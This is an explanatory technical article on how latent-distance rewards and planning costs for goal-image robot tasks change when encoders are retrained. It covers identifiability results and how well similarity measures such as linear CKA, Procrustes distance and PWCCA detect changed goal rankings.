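# How rewards based on latent distance change when the encoder is retrained

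## How an encoder turns a goal image into a reward

A latent-distance reward scores an agent by how close its current camera image is to a picture of the desired outcome, as measured by a trained neural network. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer actions that bring more reward. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, which is easy in a simulator that lists the position of every object but hard for a robot that has only a camera. With a goal image, the user avoids most of this work by arranging the scene as it should end up, photographing it, and giving the photograph to the agent.

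The agent then needs a way to compare its present view with the photograph. Comparing pixels works badly because two similar arrangements of the world can differ enormously as images, as Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) add in *Universal Planning Networks* that pixel matching is stricter than necessary, since few tasks require every pixel to agree. The usual remedy is an encoder, a network φ that maps an image to a much shorter list of numbers, called its latent. The agent compares latents instead of images.

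### The formulas

Write s for the current observation and g for the goal image. The dense form of the reward is

r(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The reward is zero when the two latents coincide and falls as they move apart. For one fixed goal, the formula puts all states in an order from nearest to farthest, which is the goal ranking.

The sparse form pays only for arrival:

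r(s, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise.

The number ε is the success threshold.

Some systems learn nothing from a reward and use the same distance to choose between plans. A second network predicts the latent ẑ_H that a sequence of H actions would lead to, and a search program looks for the sequence with the lowest latent planning cost,

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², with z_g = φ(g).

Squaring the distance doesn't change the order of the candidates. Srinivas and colleagues used the same latent distance first as the planner's cost and then as a reward for new agents. They trained their encoder so that planning with this distance would reproduce expert demonstrations, which made the distance part of the encoder's training, unlike in the two systems below.

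### Learning from latent distance: the 2018 method

Nair and colleagues worked with a robot arm that reaches for points and pushes a puck, in simulation and on a real table. They first used a simple exploration policy to move the arm at random while a camera recorded it. This gave them 100 images for the simulated reaching task and 10,000 for the other tasks.

On these images they train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample z of that distribution. Training maximises

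E[log p(image | z)] − β · KL(q(z | image) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q differs more from a standard Gaussian p. Neither term refers specifically to pucks or goals. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. The team used β = 5 and found that values from about 1 to 10 were effective.

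The agent then practises, using the mean of the encoder's distribution as the latent for each image. It draws an imagined goal z_g from a Gaussian fitted to the latents of the training images, acts, encodes the next image as z′, and receives the reward −‖z′ − z_g‖. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, improves the policy from stored steps. Because the reward is computed from latents alone, the program can attach a new goal to an old step and recompute the reward. Half of these new goals are fresh draws from the Gaussian, and the other half are states that the arm reached later in the same episode. At test time, the same encoder converts the user's photograph into a latent, which becomes the policy's goal.

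Nair and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because it worked better in trials than Mahalanobis distance, which had the stronger theoretical justification. Mahalanobis distance weights each latent dimension by the encoder's precision and can be interpreted as the probability of the goal latent. They suspect that very small encoder variances inflated the Mahalanobis rewards. They also keep fine-tuning the encoder during practice, because an improving policy reaches scenes that the autoencoder wasn't trained on and encodes arbitrarily. The reward for the same scene can therefore drift within a single run.

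They judged the result on the real robot by where the puck stopped, not by latent distance. Over 15 trials, it stopped an average of 4.5 cm from the goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used pixel error. This is good evidence that one tuned encoder can produce a usable reward, but it does not show whether a second autoencoder, trained from scratch, would rank the near misses in the same order.

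Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *What Can I Do Here?*, switched to the sparse form for a robot that practises with unfamiliar drawers, pots and toys. Their reward is −1 when the latent distance exceeds a fixed ε and 0 otherwise, which is the sparse formula minus one. They preferred a binary reward because it pushes the agent to finish the task rather than just come close. In their simulated tests, a separate threshold on the final state decides whether a trial succeeds, so the system has two definitions of success, and the agent trains on the one that depends on the encoder.

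### Planning to a goal latent: LeWorldModel

Much current work plans instead. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a world model, a network that predicts what actions will lead to. It belongs to the family of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the latent of the next frame and never its pixels. The training data are recorded images and actions, 10,000 to 20,000 episodes for each environment, without any rewards. An encoder of about 5 million weights maps each frame to a latent of 192 numbers, and a predictor of about 10 million weights takes recent latents and an action and outputs the next latent. Both learn together from one loss:

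L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

If the prediction error were the only loss term, the encoder could reduce it to zero by mapping every image to the same latent. Every state would then be at distance zero from every goal. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this collapse. It projects a batch of latents Z onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a standard Gaussian along each one. Its default weight λ is 0.1.

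To reach a goal, the program encodes the current frame and the goal image, then searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random action sequences and uses the predictor to roll each one forward for five model steps, or 25 simulator steps. It computes C for each predicted end state, keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest C, and draws the next batch around them. After at most 30 rounds in Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and 10 rounds elsewhere, the agent carries out the plan, observes the new frame and replans. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that the search ranks candidates only by C, so latent distance alone determines which plan is chosen.

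Later planners also use latent distance to the goal as the cost, though some compute it differently. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) uses the squared Euclidean cost unchanged. One implementation described in *Time-to-Goal* (2026) sums the distances for the last few predicted latents instead of using only the final one. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from an existing pretrained encoder, I-JEPA, and averages squared differences over 256 image patches, each represented by 1,280 numbers.

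Most of these systems don't train the latent distance to measure progress. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) calls it the de facto planning cost, inherited from the geometry of the latents, and tests it on pairs of frames from held-out demonstrations. LeWorldModel's latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the time between the two frames, while a cost learned from the same recordings reached 0.95. Latent distance is therefore a fair but rough guide to how far away a goal is.

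### What the designer chooses and what training fills in

| | Nair and colleagues | Khazatsky and colleagues | Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | images from random movement | trajectories from earlier, related scenes | recorded images and actions |
| Encoder's training objective | reconstruction and a Gaussian penalty | reconstruction, with quantized latents | next-latent prediction and SIGReg |
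| Role of the distance | dense reward | sparse reward | planning cost |
| Latent threshold | none | fixed ε | none |

The designer chooses everything in this table, as well as the network architecture and the form of the distance. Either the designer or a user supplies the goal image. Training sets the encoder's weights, which determine the latents and therefore the distances between them, so no one sets the distance between two particular scenes by hand. These distances determine how states rank and which ones fall within ε.

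In an invented example, each latent has two numbers. The goal image shows a puck on its mark and a robot hand at rest. The encoder records the puck's displacement on the first axis and the hand's on the second, so the goal lies at the origin, though real latents seldom separate so neatly. In state a, the hand is at rest and the puck is off its mark, with latent (2, 0). In state b, the puck is on its mark and the hand has moved away from rest, with latent (0, 3). The dense reward is −2 for a and −3 for b, and the planning costs are 4 and 9, so an agent that can reach only these two states will choose a.

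A second encoder is identical except that it doubles the first coordinate. This moves state a to (4, 0) but leaves the goal and b where they were, so b is now nearer to the goal.

| | Distance of a | Distance of b | Nearer to the goal | Success at ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder | 2 | 3 | a | a only |
| Second encoder | 4 | 3 | b | neither |

With the sparse reward, an agent that ends in state a succeeds under the first encoder but gets no reward under the second. A threshold tuned on one encoder may not suit another, because their latents have no common unit. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, avoid comparing raw latent errors across models for the same reason.

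The photograph does not determine which near miss is better. A user who cares about the puck would prefer b, and a user who cares about the hand would prefer a. Suppose the two encoders were trained with the same images, loss and architecture, and differed only in random seed. One could attribute the choice between a and b to the designer, who agreed in advance to accept whatever distances training produced, or to the learning algorithm, since nothing the designer specified favoured either state. How much this matters depends on how often retraining changes which states are closer to the goal. Some losses don't allow a stretch like the one above. SIGReg, for example, pushes all directions towards equal variance.

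### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Papers use "seed" for two things, but only a training seed affects the encoder. It fixes the encoder's initial weights and the order of its data, so changing it produces a new encoder, which may place a and b at different distances from the goal. An evaluation seed fixes the test episodes or the planner's random draws. Changing it may alter whether the agent reaches the goal, but a stays at distance 2 and b at distance 3 because the encoder is the same.

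The second kind of variation can be large. Cheung and He ran released LeWorldModel checkpoints several times, changing only the planning seed. Success ranged from 84 to 96% on Push-T and from 58 to 84% on OGBench-Cube, a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube. A comparison of two retrained encoders with one test run each could therefore show a gap that large because of the planning seed alone. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) also holds each checkpoint fixed, uses five planner seeds, and reports a standard deviation of 3.3 points for LeWorldModel on the cube task, where Cheung and He found 13.1. The noise evidently depends a good deal on the test protocol, and a handful of seeds gives a poor estimate of it.

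Repeating a test on the same checkpoint helps to separate the effect of the training seed from luck in testing. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn by imitation and use no latent-distance reward, compares two training seeds at 100 demonstrations. One scored 6 out of 10 and the other 0 out of 10, and the second scored 0 again when retested. Ten trials are few, but the repeat makes bad luck in testing a less likely explanation. However, getting exactly the same result from a repeated test is no evidence about what retraining would do. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, gets identical outcomes in every episode when an evaluation is rerun, but states that it used one seed throughout and has no estimate of what another would give.

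Changing the training seed does not always change the encoder. DINO-WM, one of the systems Maes and colleagues compare with their own, keeps a pretrained image encoder frozen and trains only the predictor. A new seed therefore changes the predicted end states of action sequences but not the distance between any two real images. Nair and colleagues report confidence intervals over 5 seeds but don't specify whether each seed had its own autoencoder, so the intervals may or may not include variation in the reward itself.

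## Which changes to a latent space alter the goal ranking

Two encoders can produce the same reward even if their latents differ for every image. If a map T converts the first encoder's latents into the second's, so that φ′(s) = T(φ(s)), then the second reward is −‖T(φ(s)) − T(φ(g))‖. Its agreement with the first reward depends on what kind of map T is.

### From shifts to nonlinear maps

If T adds the same vector to every latent, that vector cancels in the difference between any two latents. A rotation or reflection, written as an orthogonal matrix Q, preserves distances: ‖Qu − Qv‖ = ‖u − v‖. Neither kind of change alters the goal ranking or the set of states within ε of the goal.

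Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same number λ. The ranking stays the same, and so does the best policy under the dense reward, because every total reward is multiplied by the same factor. But a fixed success threshold ε now covers different states, since those within ε of the goal under the second encoder are the ones that were within ε/λ under the first.

A general linear map A changes the squared distance between u and v to (u − v)ᵀAᵀA(u − v), which weights some directions more than others unless AᵀA is a multiple of the identity. Let κ be the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. If state b is more than κ times as far from the goal as state a, then a stays nearer regardless of direction. If b is farther than a by a factor smaller than κ, their order can reverse, depending on their directions from the goal. In the earlier example, the goal is at the origin,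 a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 3). Here b is 1.5 times as far away as a, so doubling the first axis (κ = 2) reverses their order.

| Map applied to the latents | Distance of a | Distance of b | Nearer | Success at ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | a | a only |
| Shift, rotation or reflection | 2 | 3 | a | a only |
| Double both coordinates | 4 | 6 | a | neither |
| Halve the second coordinate | 2 | 1.5 | b | both |
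| Shear: add 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second | 3.6 | 3 | b | neither |

Nonlinear maps can stretch different regions in different ways. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a spiral that rotates each point of the plane about the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. The spiral preserves every state's distance to a goal at the origin, but it can change the ranking for a goal at (1, 0). The state (2, 0) starts at distance 1 from that goal, and the state (0, 1) at distance 1.41. The spiral moves the goal to (−1, 0) and the second state to (0, −1), but leaves the first state in place. The distances become 3 and 1.41, so the order reverses. Comparing two encoders on a single goal image could miss this change.

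Only similarities, which combine shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, are sure to preserve the ranking for every goal. The evidence comes from work on ordinal embedding, which reconstructs points from comparisons such as "a is closer to g than b is". Similarities leave all such comparisons unchanged, so comparisons can determine the points only up to a similarity, as *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) explains. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) draws on earlier proofs for the result that a complete set of comparisons does determine the points up to a similarity in the large-sample limit, if the points are dense in an open region. Latents that lie on a thin surface don't meet this condition, so the result may not hold for them. With a finite set of images, some small changes that aren't similarities also preserve every comparison.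 Among n random points in a unit cube, at least one can move by slightly less than 1/n² without altering any comparison, according to *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019).

### What the training objective leaves open

Two training runs with unlimited data and the lowest possible loss can still produce encoders that differ by a map T. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls an encoder statistically identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two optimal encoders, some map in that class carries one onto the other, exactly or within a tolerance τ. Structural identifiability also requires the latents to match the hidden variables that generated the data. For a goal ranking to survive retraining, the encoders need only agree with each other.

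Probabilistic PCA, the simplest case, models an image as x = Wz + noise, where W is a matrix and z is a standard Gaussian latent. Rotating z and applying the opposite rotation to W gives the same distribution of images, so both versions fit any dataset equally well. Rotation preserves the distances between latents, so it doesn't change a reward based on those distances.

More changes to the latent space are possible when a neural network f replaces W. For any smooth invertible map A with a smooth inverse (a diffeomorphism), the decoder f∘A⁻¹ applied to A(z) produces the same image as f applied to z. General deep latent-variable models therefore allow any diffeomorphism of the latent space, as Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. Nair and colleagues' autoencoder has a fixed Gaussian distribution for its latents,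 which rules out any A that would change that distribution. The spiral preserves this distribution but can still reverse a goal ranking.

Restricting the decoder can shrink the class of possible changes to the latent space. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) studies decoders built from piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, with latents drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. Under further conditions on the decoder, only affine maps remain, meaning a linear map plus a shift. If the mixture is a single standard Gaussian, an affine map that preserves it must be a rotation or reflection. In theory, the choice of activation function can therefore determine whether retraining preserves Euclidean distances. However, the theorem assumes an exact fit to the image distribution, and autoencoder training achieves only an approximate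 fit.

For many contrastive and predictive models the open class consists of invertible linear maps. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that score a candidate y for an input x by the inner product f(x)ᵀg(y) and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Contrastive predictive coding, which picks the true image patch out of a set of distractors, has this form, and so does GPT-2. If two trained models assign the same probabilities, the log-ratio for any two candidates must match:

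[g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)]ᵀ f′(x) = [g(y₁) − g(y₂)]ᵀ f(x).

For a latent of M numbers, M pairs of candidates with linearly independent differences give a system of equations whose solution is f′(x) = Af(x), where A is invertible. Roeder and colleagues call the need for enough varied candidates the diversity condition. A classifier, for example, needs at least M + 1 classes to meet it.

The result excludes every nonlinear distortion, which is enough for training a linear classifier on the latents but not for a goal reward. Doubling the first coordinate of f and halving the first coordinate of g leaves every inner product unchanged, and so the predictions and the loss, but this is the same stretch that puts b ahead of a. Stronger assumptions can rule out this stretch. Nelson and colleagues cite a theorem for InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, that leaves only rigid maps (shifts, rotations and reflections)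 if the training augmentations satisfy an isotropy condition in the latent space. Checking that condition requires access to the true hidden variables.

### Why Euclidean distance requires a flat decoder

Syrota and colleagues looked for a distance that stays the same under any diffeomorphism of the latent space. They measure a path between two latents by decoding each point on it and adding up the distance travelled in image space. The length of the shortest such path is the geodesic distance. For a small latent step u, the squared length is uᵀJᵀJu, where J is the decoder's matrix of derivatives. If two decoders produce the same surface of images, a path along that surface has the same length whichever latent coordinates describe it. Geodesic distances therefore agree across perfectly fitted models.

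The argument needs a smooth decoder and four further assumptions:

- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The decoder is injective, so no two latents produce the same image.
- J has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the image.
- All decoders that the model allows have the same set of possible outputs.

The compactness assumption matters little in practice, because computers store only a bounded range of numbers, and the team's Proposition 4.8 takes the latent space to be all of ℝⁿ. The injectivity assumption is more restrictive, because ordinary variational autoencoders may not satisfy it.

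Proposition 4.8 concerns the straight-line distance that goal rewards use. This distance is proportional to the decoder's own distance only if JᵀJ is the same multiple of the identity at every latent. The derivatives of JᵀJ are then zero, and curvature is computed from those derivatives, so the surface of images has zero curvature in the sense that a rolled-up sheet of paper does and a sphere does not. If the two distances are equal, not just proportional, retrained latent spaces can differ only by translations, rotations and reflections. Syrota and colleagues conclude that Euclidean latent distances are either unidentifiable or require a flat decoder. In their own retraining test, geodesic distances varied less than Euclidean ones.

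Even for simple images, a latent space can fail to be flat. Nelson and colleagues consider a white square on a black background. When the square only slides sideways, each small shift flips the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal latent steps can match equal image steps. Once the square's size varies too, the same shift flips more pixels for a large square than for a small one, so equal latent steps no longer match equal image steps.

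The proof assumes that Euclidean distance is identifiable exactly when the decoder's own metric is Euclidean. This limits its reach, because something other than the decoder's metric could fix the latents. In the extreme case, if a designer allowed only one decoder, however curved, every perfect fit would share the same latents and hence the same Euclidean distances. The proposition is best read as a warning about flexible decoders fitted to unlabelled images, with nothing else to constrain the latents.

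Flatness can also be approximate. Nelson and colleagues prove that if a model's outputs are identifiable and its decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two optimal encoders differ by at most τ = c√(2L + L²)Δ after a rigid map, where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. When L = 0, the encoders agree exactly up to a rigid map. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a state to the goal can differ by at most 2τ between the two encoders. Two states can therefore swap places in the goal ranking only if their distances to the goal differ by at most 4τ.

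### When a Gaussian regularizer fixes the latents up to rotation

LeJEPA is the training recipe that LeWorldModel extends to control. It pulls together the latents of two related views, such as nearby video frames, and applies the same Gaussian penalty, SIGReg. Klindt and colleagues prove that this recipe can determine the latents up to rotation or reflection. Their theorem assumes the following:

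- The world has N hidden variables z with the distribution N(0, I), and an unknown function g turns them into observations.
- The two views in a training pair satisfy z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is independent standard Gaussian noise and the same ρ, between 0 and 1, applies to every variable.
- The encoder's latent has exactly N numbers.
- The latents h(z) = φ(g(z)) follow N(0, I) exactly.
- Training finds the global minimum of E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² among all (measurable) maps that meet the previous condition.

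Under these assumptions the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this value only if h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q.

The proof starts from the fixed variance of the latents, which makes minimising the distance between two views the same as maximising their correlation. Each coordinate of h splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares of variance w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1. The correlation between views is

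w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only when w₁ = 1. At ρ = 0.9, a purely quadratic coordinate would have a correlation of just 0.81. The best map is therefore linear, and a linear map that preserves the standard Gaussian is orthogonal. This argument excludes the spiral, which meets the Gaussian condition but lowers the correlation.

Two retrained encoders that reach this optimum differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they agree on every distance and goal ranking. A fixed ε also works for both, because the regularizer sets the unit of length. This holds however curved the function g is. The result doesn't contradict Syrota and colleagues, because LeJEPA learns from pairs of views and doesn't rely on a decoder's metric. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove the remaining rotation and recover individual variables, which helps with interpreting the latents but doesn't change a Euclidean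 reward.

Klindt and colleagues extend the result to planning. If rotating the state leaves all costs unchanged, planning in the learned latents gives the same best plan and the same value as planning in the true variables. The squared distance to a goal meets this condition when state and goal rotate together, as they do when one encoder processes both images. The condition would fail if a program stored a goal latent from one encoder and compared it with states from another. The theorem also assumes the effects of actions are known, whereas a real planner has to learn to predict them.

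It is uncertain how much of this carries over to LeWorldModel. The size of its latent need not match the number of hidden variables, and it trains with a nonlinear predictor, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a test with eight hidden variables, Klindt and colleagues found almost the same recovery with such a predictor (0.988) as without one (0.989), but they warn that an expressive predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion of the latents.

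The Gaussian assumption is harder to satisfy. Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent variables, stationary statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee that every optimum is linear. They then trained encoders on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. Linear recovery reached an R² of 0.95 when the joint angles were drawn from the Gaussian process, but never exceeded 0.5 overall when they came from recordings of a goal-directed policy, which are closer to ordinary robot data. This is strong evidence that the latents stop matching the joint angles, but weaker evidence that retraining changes goal rankings, because every retrained encoder might learn the same distorted version of the angles.

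### Variation from finite data and imperfect training

All these classes describe what remains open after a perfect fit. Real training uses a finite number of images and stops short of the best loss, so encoders can also differ in ways that the objective would rule out in the limit. Klindt and colleagues bound this extra error for LeJEPA. If the loss exceeds its optimum by δ and the covariance of the latents differs from the identity by ω, then some orthogonal Q satisfies

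E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ω + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

The bound is loose when the two views are nearly identical, as neighbouring video frames are. With ω = 0 and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound rises from about 0.06 at ρ = 0.9 to about 0.76 at ρ = 0.99. It also doesn't give the number of images needed to reduce δ to a given level.

Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of contrastive encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured how well a linear map could align each pair. Alignment improved with longer training, more data and wider networks, but it can remain imperfect at realistic scales. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M and found an average error of 13% of the latent space's diameter even after the best linear map. Both tests allow any linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others.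 Such stretching can reorder goals, so two encoders can align closely on these tests and still rank goals differently.

Differences between encoders in a retraining experiment can come both from an imperfect fit and from the objective allowing more than one solution. More data and better optimisation should reduce the first source of variation but cannot remove the second. Even when the objective allows many solutions, retrained encoders may still be similar, because the initial weights, the architecture and the optimiser may keep steering training towards similar ones. But for a contrastive encoder whose loss permits any linear map, more images of the same kind cannot determine whether a or b is nearer to the goal.

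## Measuring how far two encoders differ

A representation-similarity measure compares the latents that two encoders produce for the same images and gives a single number for how well they agree. For n images, let X be the first encoder's table of latents, with one row per image and one column per latent dimension, and let Y be the same table for the second encoder. The tables may have different numbers of columns. Centring both tables, by subtracting each column's mean from its entries, removes any constant shift between the two latent spaces.

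Measures differ in which changes to a latent space they ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these measures, argues that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. If latent distance is used only to rank states by how close they are to a goal, those changes are shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Scaling no longer qualifies when the distance is compared with a fixed threshold ε.

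### Five measures and what they ignore

The most popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. On centred tables it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one latent number from each encoder. The score runs from 0 to 1. It reaches 1 only if one table is a rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled copy of the other, so a perfect score guarantees identical goal rankings among the tested images. These invariances match those of a goal ranking, though not those of a fixed success threshold.

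Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one table until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures what remains:

d = min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖_F = (‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)^½

Here Q is orthogonal and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the tables are centred but not rescaled, d is zero only when the encoders differ by a rigid map, which is what a sparse reward with a fixed ε requires. Dividing each table by its Frobenius norm first removes differences of scale, which makes the distance suitable for a goal ranking. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, found that this step substantially changed which properties of a network the distance detected.

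Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes the dissimilarity of every pair of n images within each encoder, then correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 values. The user chooses the dissimilarity measure and the type of correlation. Euclidean distance with Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, has the same invariances as a goal ranking. The version in ReSi compares latents by Pearson correlation, which can change when the latent space is rotated. Even the Euclidean version measures more than a goal reward depends on, because it also compares distances between pairs that have no state in common.

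Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The score is their weighted average:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the i-th sum from X, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weights favour sums that account for more of X.

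If Y = XA for an invertible matrix A, every ρᵢ equals 1, so PWCCA, their weighted average, also equals 1. Two retrained contrastive encoders can differ by such a map, so they could have a PWCCA of 1 and still rank states differently. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to linear maps because such maps change the weights, but changing the weights doesn't affect the average when every ρᵢ is 1. PWCCA also equals 1 for any two encoders whose tables have full rank if each latent has at least as many numbers as there are images.

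Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k images closest to image i under each encoder and computes the share that both sets contain:

overlap(i) = |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The Jaccard version divides by the size of the union instead, so 5 shared neighbours out of 10 give an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard score of 0.33. Scores are usually averaged over images. With Euclidean neighbours, overlap doesn't change when the latents are shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled, and neither does a goal ranking. Overlap also doesn't depend on the order within the nearest k or on anything farther away. ReSi finds neighbours by cosine similarity, which depends on the position of the origin, so shifting the latents can change the result.

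This table shows whether each measure scores an encoder as identical to an altered copy of itself.

| Measure | Shift, rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | One axis stretched | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | goal ranking |
| Procrustes, centred, original size | yes | no | no | fixed ε |
| Procrustes, centred, unit norm | yes | yes | no | goal ranking |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman | yes | yes | no | goal ranking |
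| PWCCA | yes | yes | yes | neither |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean | yes | yes | not in general | ranking near each image |

### A high score that hides a changed goal

Choosing a similarity measure with the right invariances determines what a perfect score means, but retrained encoders rarely get a perfect score. The goal can change a lot even when the score is only slightly below 1.

Suppose two encoders both record the position of a robot arm, x, with variance 1. Each has one further coordinate, independent of the rest, with variance 0.04. In the first encoder this is the position of a cube, and in the second it is the lighting. Only the arm coordinate covaries between the encoders, so the numerator of linear CKA is 1. Each factor in the denominator is √(1² + 0.04²) = √1.0016, which gives

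CKA = 1/1.0016 ≈ 0.998.

When the arm, cube and lighting in the goal image are all at their average values, the first encoder ranks states whose arm is already in place by the cube's distance from its target, and the second ranks them by how much their lighting differs from the goal image. The two rankings are unrelated. If the coordinates are Gaussian and ε is 0.1, 38% of these states succeed under each encoder, but only 15% succeed under both, as expected by chance. An agent trained on the second encoder's reward gains nothing by moving the cube.

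The score is high because linear CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each encoder, with each pair weighted by the product of the two directions' variances. Even if both encoders had recorded the cube, it would have added only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 to the numerator.

SIGReg pushes the latent coordinates towards equal variances, but CKA could still miss a single changed coordinate in a large latent space. If all coordinates have equal variance, CKA is 0.5 when two encoders share one of two coordinates, but 0.995 when they share 191 of the 192 in a latent the size of LeWorldModel's.

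If the latents are jointly Gaussian and the goal lies at the mean of both latent spaces, linear CKA equals the Pearson correlation between the two encoders' squared distances to the goal. This holds because, for jointly Gaussian latents, the covariance between the squares of two centred coordinates is twice the square of their covariance. In the arm-and-cube example, the correlation between squared distances is 0.998 across all states because the arm is far from its target in most of them. The encoders disagree only among states close to success.

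The next table compares this example with the earlier one, in which the second encoder doubles the first axis. The values hold if the coordinates are independent Gaussians with equal variances before the doubling and the goal is at the mean.

| Measure | First axis doubled | Arm and cube |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 = identical) | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Procrustes, unit norm (0 = identical, 1.41 = farthest) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
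| PWCCA (1 = identical) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overlap of the 10 states nearest the goal, out of 1,000 | about 8 | about 2 |

CKA and Procrustes distance both score the arm-and-cube pair as more similar than the stretched pair, although the arm-and-cube encoders share far fewer of the states nearest to the goal. PWCCA detects the missing cube but gives the stretched pair a perfect score.

### Tests on networks that differ in their seed

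The standard evidence for these measures comes from networks trained for classification or language. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while PWCCA did so 11.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On Transformers, every measure did clearly better than guessing, and the differences between measures were small.

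Matching layers is an easier test than preserving a goal ranking. The corresponding layer only has to be more similar than its neighbouring layers, and a few large directions can be enough to make it so. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared mainly their largest principal directions. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 units, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. They also argue that distances between images are similar across networks because large directions dominate those distances. The arm-and-cube pair is similar in the same sense.

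In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in training seed. Under PWCCA, the paired models were so dissimilar that layer 7 of one was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA separated the effect of seed from the effect of depth better: layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

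Ding and colleagues then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, beginning with the smallest, until each measure showed a larger change than a new seed produces. They tracked how accurately a linear classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change exceeds the seed baseline | Classifier accuracy at that point |
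|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

This is the arm-and-cube problem in a real network. Small components carried useful information, but CKA barely changed when they were removed. In wider benchmarks, Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure they tried.

Both studies first counted robustness to the seed in a measure's favor. This makes sense for finding corresponding layers, but not for studying goal rewards, where the aim is to measure the seed's effect. PWCCA's large distances between BERT models that differ only in seed might reflect noise in low-variance directions, or differences that would matter to a goal. Ding and colleagues found that some of the variation between seeds affected accuracy, and their later benchmarks score a measure higher if it detects that variation.

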